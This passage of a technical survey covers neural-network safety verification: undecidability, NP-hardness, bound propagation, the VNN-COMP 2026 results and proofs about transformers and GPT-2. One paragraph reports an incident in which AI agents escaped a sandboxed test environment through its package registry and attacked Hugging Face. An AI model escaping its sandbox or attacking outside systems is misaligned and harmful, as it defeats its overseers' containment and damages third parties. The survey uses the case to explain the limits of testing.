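$$\forall x\, \forall s\; \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s),$$

which means that no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. Logicians call this a $\Pi_1$ statement: a claim that every case passes a check that a computer can perform. The opposite claim, that some input causes a violation, is a $\Sigma_1$ statement. A counterexample proves the $\Sigma_1$ claim, but passed tests don't prove the $\Pi_1$ claim.

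Their main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI ran agents in an isolated test environment, and the agents escaped through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and the results were correct for the cases tested, but those cases didn't include the combination of several previously unknown vulnerabilities that the agents used.

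A stronger AI tester would find more violations within a given budget, but it would not remove this limitation. Kang and Kim prove that any search that proposes inputs, checks each one, and eventually stops according to a computable rule will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to a table and get a procedure that classifies all programs correctly, which can't exist.

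The safety claim is decidable for a finite system, since a search could in principle try every possibility. Kang and Kim still treat it as $\Pi_1$ because no real search comes close to doing so. This is a reasonable description of practice, but the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to finite systems.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a proof for one particular system, even an unbounded one. Such proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes a violation. Suppose a robot starts at speed 0 and at each step changes its speed from $v$ to

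$$\frac{v + u}{2},$$

where $u$ is the output of a network. If a verifier has proved that $u$ never exceeds 2, then the speed never exceeds 2 either, because the average of two numbers that are at most 2 is at most 2. This short argument covers infinitely many steps, although it runs none of them.

AI may be more useful for finding safety proofs than for testing. A safety proof is finite and a program can check it, so finding one is enough. The search may still fail, since any given consistent system of axioms leaves some true $\Pi_1$ statements without a proof. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system together with its safety proof, rather than look for a proof after building it. A safety proof also depends on assumptions about the checker and the deployed system.

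### Panigrahy and Sharan's incompatibility theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use Turing's self-reference to reach a more dramatic conclusion: a safe and trusted AI system can't be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define the three terms strictly:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
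- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a nonzero chance of solving that problem too.

In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system $A$ is deterministic, always stops, and classifies programs by whether they stop. A program $G$ runs $A$ on the text of $G$, then loops forever if $A$ outputs "stops" and stops immediately otherwise.

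A safe $A$ can't answer "stops", because $G$ would then not stop. So $A$ gives some other answer, and $G$ stops. A human who assumes that $A$ is safe can conclude from this argument that $G$ stops, but $A$ can never give that answer.

Two extensions make the result harder to dismiss. The first adds a finite time limit $T$. For any deterministic, safe and trusted system, there is a program that can be shown by a short argument not to stop within $T$ steps, but the system must answer "don't know" on it unless the system itself runs for nearly $T$ steps. The second relaxes the definition of safety to let the system state probabilities that are within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always stops, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

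The conclusion about AGI still depends heavily on the definitions. The human's proof assumes that $A$ is safe, which may be wrong, so it establishes only that if $A$ is safe, then $G$ stops. $A$ could state the same conditional without contradiction. $A$ fails only because, under the definition of AGI, the human's conclusion counts as proved once people trust $A$, while $A$ must give an unconditional verdict.

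Another system could also solve $G$ easily. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that we can then build a new $G$ around that system. The same construction would work on a person, though, if a program could read the person's answer and do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general. A system that failed only on puzzles about its own answers would not be an AGI by their definition, but it could match humans on all other tasks.

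Their notion of safety is also very different from the one that matters for harmful outputs. A system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison makes no false claims, so it can count as safe. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a network never produces a certain output. It does show that a sound verifier for termination can't be complete, and it constructs a specific program on which the verifier must abstain.

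### Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

When linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs, we can always decide whether a fixed ReLU network produces an unsafe output for some permitted input. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given a suitable certificate. Unless P = NP, which few researchers believe, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

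The argument turns logical formulas into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then two small building blocks compute "not" and "or":

$$\mathrm{not}(x) = 1 - x, \qquad \mathrm{or}(x, y, z) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x - y - z).$$

The ReLU in the second block makes the result exactly 1 whether one, two or all three inputs are true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through a formula with three clauses, here written with the letters $a$ to $d$:

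$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } b \text{ or } c \text{ or } d).$$

The network computes each clause and adds up the results. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ true and $d$ false, every clause is true and the output is 3. If $b$ is false instead, the second clause is false and the output is 2. Proving that such a network never outputs 3 would prove that no assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether any assignment makes an arbitrary formula with three terms per clause true is NP-complete, so verifying networks is at least as hard.

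But a network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a block that was meant to exclude values in the middle, and Sälzer and Lange found that it doesn't. For example, take the eight clauses that we can form from $a$, $b$ and $c$ by negating any selection of them. No assignment satisfies all eight. But if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, and the faulty block accepts the input. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

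$$\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is 0 only if $x$ is 0 or 1. With this repair the result holds.

They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is no harder than NP. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. Once we know the pattern of which ReLUs do which, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find an unsafe input that fits the pattern or show that there is none. The pattern can therefore serve as the certificate. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

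Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays just as hard when the network has a single hidden layer and one output, or when its weights and constants are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. Any violation has a short certificate, but under the standard assumption that NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. These are worst cases. The theorem's hard networks encode logic problems, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. On the collision-avoidance networks, the verifier had to branch on far fewer than the full 300 ReLUs.

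### Transformers are harder to verify

For transformers, the difficulty of deciding safety depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and return a single verdict, as a spam filter does. They ask whether such a transformer accepts at least one text. If "accept" means that the output is unsafe, this is the standard verification question.

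| Length of the text | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited precision, or precision that grows slowly with length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |
| At most $n$ tokens, with $n$ counted as part of the problem's size | Any computable arithmetic | NP-complete |
| At most $n$ tokens, with only the digits of $n$ counted | Any computable arithmetic | NEXPTIME-complete |

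NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. The last two rows differ only in how the problem's size is measured. A length limit of 1,000,000,000 takes ten digits to write but allows a text of a billion tokens, so the certificate can be far longer than the description of the problem.

Undecidability doesn't require an elaborate architecture. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved it for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. These networks can evaluate polynomials in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. Suppose a text of ten tokens contains three $a$'s and two $b$'s. If the first layer gives every token equal weight, it computes the share of $a$'s, 0.3, at every position. The second layer can then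 average a value of 0.3 at each $b$ and 0 elsewhere, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{10} = \frac{3 \times 2}{10^2} = 0.06.$$

The network has multiplied the two counts, apart from a known scaling factor. We can therefore build a transformer that accepts a text only if its token counts solve a given polynomial equation. Whether it accepts any text then depends on whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide this for every equation. The argument needs texts of unlimited length and numerical precision that grows with text length, so it doesn't apply to a deployed model with a fixed context window.

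The problem is decidable with fixed precision, but it can still be extremely hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which each attention step selects exactly one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for these problems needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

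A small transformer can check a very long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number $n$, but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. For $n = 8$, that is about $10^{77}$ tokens. If acceptance were the unsafe output, no test or user could ever trigger it, and the network would be safe under any realistic limit on text length.

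This suggests that a specification should include the maximum input length, since omitting it can make a difficult problem practically hopeless. Bergsträßer and colleagues also propose looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters and so might be easier to verify. They have already found that the upper bound on the difficulty drops to exponential time with a certificate if attention is restricted to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost.

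### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Verifiers can avoid exponential running times by giving up completeness. *Bound propagation* computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every output the network can produce for a set of inputs. Its simplest form, *interval analysis*, tracks the range of each number but ignores how the numbers depend on each other.

Consider a network with one hidden layer that computes

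$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x).$$

The output is positive for inputs between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, so the network gives one label to 0 and the other to −2 and 2. For inputs between −0.9 and 0.9, the true output is at least 0.1. Interval analysis bounds each of the two ReLUs separately by 0.9 and doesn't account for the two never being positive at once. It therefore returns a lower bound of $1 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.8$ and can't confirm the label. For an interval centered at 0, it succeeds only if the inputs stay less than 0.5 away from 0.

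Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no ReLU network fully avoids this problem. If three points on a line have alternating labels, and each is surrounded by a region that extends to the border of the next, then every network that classifies the regions correctly satisfies some robustness property that interval analysis can't prove.

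For networks with one hidden layer, the limit remains even if there are gaps between the regions. Mirman and colleagues place points with alternating labels at a distance of 2 from each other and require the correct label within a distance $\alpha$ of each point. No such network can be proved correct by interval analysis if the number of points is at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\alpha} \right\rceil + 5,$$

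where the brackets mean rounding up. With $\alpha = 0.5$, nine points are enough, although the regions are a full unit apart. Networks with one hidden layer that classify all nine regions correctly do exist. Interval analysis just can't prove that they do.

Deeper networks can do better. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the function's true range, for every box of inputs. This result is called *interval universal approximation*. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proved it for ReLU networks, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended it to most activation functions in use.

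This is consistent with the theorem about three points, which requires proofs right up to the border where the label changes. The output approaches 0 there, so any fixed error eventually exceeds it. If we accept a gap around the border, however narrow, a suitable network exists. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why provably robust image classifiers were much less accurate than ordinary ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because those classifiers needed proofs only within a fixed distance of each image.

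Whether interval analysis succeeds therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For inputs between 0 and 1, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$ give the same output. Interval analysis returns the exact range, 0 to 1, for the first but −1 to 2 for the second.

Finding a provable version of a network is hard. The known constructions are exponentially large, and Wang and colleagues showed that no efficient general alternative exists under standard assumptions. They studied how hard it is to estimate the range of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If each end of the estimate may be off by ½, the task is trivial, because "from ½ to ½" is always an acceptable answer. For any smaller tolerance, it is harder than NP-complete problems. An efficient way to rewrite any network so that interval analysis gives tight bounds would also solve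 this problem, so no such method exists, even for networks that are already robust. Developers who want interval proofs therefore usually train a network to be provable from the start.

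## Proofs about particular trained networks

Many trained networks are far easier to verify than the worst cases in the last section. For some of them, verifiers have proved that an unsafe output is impossible even though no rule outside the network blocks it. A network with two inputs is enough to show how these proofs work.

### Bounding a network with two ReLUs

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

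$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose outputs above 1.5 are unsafe and we want to prove that none can occur.

Interval analysis bounds each difference between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but don't settle the claim, because the method again doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs are never both positive.

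Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the same argument works with $h_1$ and $h_2$ swapped. The two cases cover every permitted input, so $y$ is always at most 1.

We could also cut the range of $x_1$ into $k$ equal slices and leave $x_2$ alone. On each slice, interval analysis gives an upper bound of $1 + 1/k$. Proving a limit of 1.5 takes two slices, and proving a limit of 1.01 takes 100. The single split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ gives the exact maximum. Cutting up input ranges works well for networks with a few inputs. Image networks have thousands, so their verifiers mostly split on the signs of ReLU inputs instead.

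### Lines instead of intervals

*Linear bound propagation* keeps more information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, both differences run from −1 to 1, so

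$$h_1 \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2}.$$

When we add these bounds, the inputs cancel and leave $y \le 1$. This proves the claim without any split.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for networks with many layers by working backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To find an upper bound, CROWN replaces each positively weighted ReLU with its upper line and each negatively weighted one with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of such a sum over a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

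Every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a correct lower line, but some give much better bounds than others. For the lower bound on $y$, equal slopes for the two ReLUs give 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 give −1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a common rule, which minimises the area between the two lines by setting $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and to 0 if it is smaller. A refinement called α-CROWN instead adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final bound. If the adjustment stops early, the bound may be looser but is still sound.

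A ReLU is *stable* if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region. It then either always passes its input on or always returns 0, so it needs no approximation. More ReLUs are stable over smaller input regions, which is one reason proofs about small regions are much easier.

Another way to keep track of shared dependencies is a *zonotope*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre point plus a set of directions, along each of which we may move by any amount from −1 to 1. We can write the inputs of the example as

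$$x_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_1, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_2,$$

where each $e$ stands for an unknown number from −1 to 1. Each ReLU lies in a band between two parallel lines with slope ½, and a new symbol records the position within the band:

$$h_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_4.$$

In the sum, the inputs cancel again, and $y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 e_3 + \tfrac14 e_4$ lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so the description grows with the network. Albarghouthi notes that tools therefore limit the number of symbols, which makes them faster but less precise.

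### Branch and bound

Linear bounds aren't always this good. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the function

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to ½ and then stays there. The upper line for the first ReLU is $(x+1)/2$, and the lower line for the second is $\alpha(x - \tfrac12)$. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the difference is ¾ for every $x$, and any other slope gives a higher maximum. Linear bounds therefore can't prove that $f$ never exceeds 0.6.

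They can if we split on the sign of $x$. For negative $x$, both ReLUs return 0. For positive $x$, the first ReLU equals $x$, and using a slope of 1 for the second gives an upper bound of $x - (x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$.

*Branch and bound* automates this combination:

1. Compute bounds for the whole input region.
2. If they prove the claim, stop. If some input violates the claim, report it as a counterexample.
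3. Otherwise, split on one input or one unstable ReLU, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The claim holds once the verifier has proved it for every part. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but in practice good bounds often prove the claim for a large part without splitting it further. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions from earlier splits in its linear bounds and processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

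Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that standard implementations must keep all the weights and bound coefficients on a single GPU. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several GPUs.

### Training networks to be provable

*Certified training* reduces an upper bound on a network's worst error in a region around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the examples themselves. In the interval version, the trainer sends a box around each image through the network, takes the worst scores the resulting intervals allow, and adjusts the weights to improve them. This pushes the network towards weights that give tight intervals.

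Interval bounds alone tend to make training too cautious and reduce accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore combines two losses:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on the worst altered image that a search finds, and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the error on the worst scores that the intervals allow. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

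Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct if every pixel value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design reached only 57.2% accuracy, and proofs covered 35.5% of the images. Even a change of 8 is hard to see, so accuracy fell substantially for a guarantee that covers only small changes.

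Some comparisons are inconclusive because the proofs take too long to finish. A wider network had higher accuracy for changes of up to 2, at 85.4%, but the verifier completed proofs for only 60.3% of the images. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the images for this network and on 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were provable, the wider network would lead with 74.6% against 72.6%.

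It is also possible to make a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. A tool called Relusplitter does this by rewriting the network to have more unstable ReLUs. The 2026 contest included a benchmark of original and rewritten networks with 96 true claims. α,β-CROWN proved all 96, but SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without branching, proved only 28.

### Collision avoidance

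The ACAS Xu networks are the standard example of networks whose weights alone make an unsafe output impossible. Their five inputs are the distance, angle and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, and no added rule stops a network from giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

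One property that Katz and colleagues defined in 2017 covers an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, flying almost directly towards the network's own aircraft at high speed. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score for any input in this region. They proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. The region is defined by ranges of physical quantities, whereas a robustness proof would cover the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter. It is still narrow, and the proof doesn't apply to an aircraft 2,000 feet away.

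Verification of these networks has become much faster. The contest checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 claims. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 claims within the limit of 116 seconds each. The fastest tools took less than three seconds on many of the true claims.

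These verifiers proved 139 of the claims and refuted 47. Although all the networks do the same job and come from the same project, a property that holds for one can fail for another. A proof therefore applies only to one set of weights, and any retraining requires a new proof.

### From one decision to unlimited time

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single decision. Proving it doesn't show that a long series of decisions keeps two aircraft apart, because each advisory changes the situation in which the network makes the next one.

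*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends the guarantee to unlimited time with a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are acceptable in each situation. Engineers first prove that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever, using a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A network verifier then proves that the network always follows the rule.

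Take a car that approaches an obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and make one decision per second. At a speed of $v$, it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. If it accelerates for one second, it travels up to $v + 1$ metres and reaches a speed of up to $v + 2$. Accelerating is therefore acceptable only if the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

$$d \;>\; (v + 1) + \frac{(v+2)^2}{10}.$$

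At 10 m/s, this distance is 25.4 metres. A car that brakes whenever the condition fails can still stop in time after every decision, so it never hits the obstacle. The verifier has to show that the network selects braking in every state where the car can still stop but the condition fails, not just in states near an example.

The envelope is only a specification. Nothing checks the network's choice against the rule or overrides it at run time, so the proof is about an unconstrained network. The condition contains $v^2$, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues also built a tool that breaks such problems into linear ones. For a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, they proved safety over unlimited time in two scenarios. In unsafe scenarios, they identified all the regions that contain counterexamples.

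The proof depends on the model of the physical world. If rain reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², the theorem no longer applies, although the network and the proof are unchanged.

Another approach trains a second network as a *safety certificate*, which marks a set of states as safe. A verifier then has to prove that no marked state violates the safety constraints and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The contest included 12 such certificates, for systems with two to six state variables. The verifiers checked every state within fixed bounds, proved six of the certificates valid, and refuted the other six.

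A related benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone's controller. The leading tool proved 68 of 80 claims and refuted the other 12. To make the task easier, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs are therefore about the imitation, and applying them to a real drone would require a bound on the imitation's error.

### The 2026 verification contest

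Ladner and colleagues report that thirteen verifiers competed on 24 benchmarks in the regular part of VNN-COMP 2026. The contest was smaller the year before, with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Researchers propose the benchmarks, and one enters the regular part if at least half of the participants vote for it. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each claim. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

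α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That doesn't mean that a verifier can settle 94% of the questions a developer might ask. Almost a third of the claims, 1,080, come from a single benchmark with very small networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Its rate on the rest was 91%. Some other benchmarks leave out easy cases on purpose, which lowers the rate.

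The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Permitted inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | All states within fixed bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | A box around the paraphrases of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
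| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, up to 3.8 million parameters | Small changes to one photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Changes to some or all pixels of one photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel of one photograph | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The sentence classifiers belong to the benchmark that makes up almost a third of the contest. Of the networks in the contest, they are the most relevant to chatbot safety. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes this vector as input. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contains all their vectors. Most points in the box don't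 correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be an input that no user could type. A new paraphrase can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, an older image classifier with about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the vision transformers. If only a few of an image's 150,528 pixel values can change, most ReLUs probably stay stable and the verifier has little to approximate. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 claims about the vision transformers unsettled, even though these networks have just two or three layers and their designers had already simplified them by replacing layer normalisation. That share overstates the difficulty somewhat, because the benchmark excludes claims that basic linear bounds can prove.

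A tool called ACT reported that all 200 claims about the vision transformers hold. This is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases in which a search found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and settled 3,108 claims. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. The contest recorded no incorrect result for it, which is good evidence that it is reliable but does not prove that its code is sound. The same is true of the hand-written tools.

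Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts combine false proofs with reports of violations that lack a valid counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because it makes an unsafe network appear safe. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only error was on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find.

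SobolBox shows why a record of correct answers can't replace soundness. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. On a benchmark for a controller that steers aircraft on the taxiway, it was right about all 60 claims, but it had only tested the 59 that hold, thoroughly, without proving any of them.

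### Attention is harder to bound than ReLU

Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A ReLU is easy to enclose between two lines, but the product $qk$ of two changing numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, two planes lie above it:

$$qk \le q - k + 1, \qquad qk \le k - q + 1.$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly this value, but the first gives 3. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the product is again −1, but the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. Earlier transformer verifiers always used the same plane. Taking the smaller value at each point would give a tighter bound, but the result is no longer a plane, and combining many such bounds would take exponential time.

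Liu and colleagues solve this with a ReLU. If $A$ and $B$ are the two planes, then

$$\min(A, B) = A - \max(0,\ A - B).$$

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line $\alpha(A - B)$ gives the bound $(1-\alpha)A + \alpha B$, which is again a plane. The verifier can search for a good value of $\alpha$ for each product, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

They tested the method on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how far one word's vector could move, with the other words fixed, before the verifier could no longer prove that the classification would stay the same. For the six-layer models, this distance was up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier method. With one layer there was little difference,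 because approximation errors build up over fewer layers.

Such a guarantee covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the proved distance. It also concerns a choice between two labels, which is much simpler than choosing a chatbot's next token.

### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked that version from end to end, including whether its next-token prediction stays the same when the vectors of all the prompt's tokens change slightly. The changes were typically 3% to 7% of what it takes to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the original prompt is the only one within that range that anyone can type. Running the model once would show what it does on that prompt. The verification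 adds a guarantee about nearby vectors, which matters mainly if an attacker can feed in vectors directly.

Even this isn't a complete proof. The method replaces a stack of layers with a linear approximation around the prompt and adds a margin for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a guaranteed margin, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and double it, because this gives tighter results. They searched for violations in 450 cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, and found none. This is strong evidence, but the error could still exceed the margin between the samples.

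Their results for the first layer don't need the estimate. For example, they studied two attention heads that other researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel. When the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its attention on the same token in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only one. At 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads. These results describe the model's internal behavior and don't rule out any output.

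In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on the difference between individual GPT-2 layers and simpler networks trained to imitate them. Researchers often use these simpler networks because their features are easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff defined the inputs by replacing words with synonyms and enclosing the resulting vectors in a continuous region. For one layer, training the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%.

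These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", because the approximation errors grow from layer to layer until the bounds are no longer useful. They propose verifying each block of layers separately, then showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region proved for the next. So far, the proved regions are too small. In one GPT-2 layer, for example, the region would have to be about five times as large.

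Better verifiers can't help if the property is false. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym. No sound method can prove that the prediction for these sentences stays the same under such replacements. Developers would have to train a more robust model before they could prove this.

Proofs are easier when they concern a narrow task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts a circuit, the part of a transformer that handles a given task, and restricts the inputs to a finite set and the outputs to a few candidate tokens. An automated solver can then check, for example, whether the circuit matches the full model's behaviour on the task. The finite set makes an exact answer possible, but the guarantee applies only to that task.

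In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate very small transformers are across all possible inputs. The models were trained to find the largest number in a short list. Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy but takes a long computation. The researchers used what they knew about how the models work to write shorter proofs, and compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, because the researchers had to assume the worst about every part of the model they didn't understand. Even a proof of 95% accuracy allows errors on up to one list in twenty, and it need not identify which ones.

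## Bounds on the probability of an unsafe language-model response

Under pure sampling, the probability of a forbidden response is never zero, but a proof can establish an upper bound on it. Researchers now compute such bounds for real language models. Some of the bounds hold with certainty and others only with high confidence.

### What clean samples prove

The simplest method is to sample many responses and count the unsafe ones. If each response is independently unsafe with the same unknown probability $p$, the chance that $n$ responses are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. This chance would be very small if $p$ were large, so finding no unsafe responses is evidence that $p$ is small.

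The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a standard method from 1934, makes this precise. For a confidence level of $1-a$, it excludes every $p$ that would produce a clean record with a probability below $a/2$. Solving $(1-p)^n = a/2$ gives the upper bound

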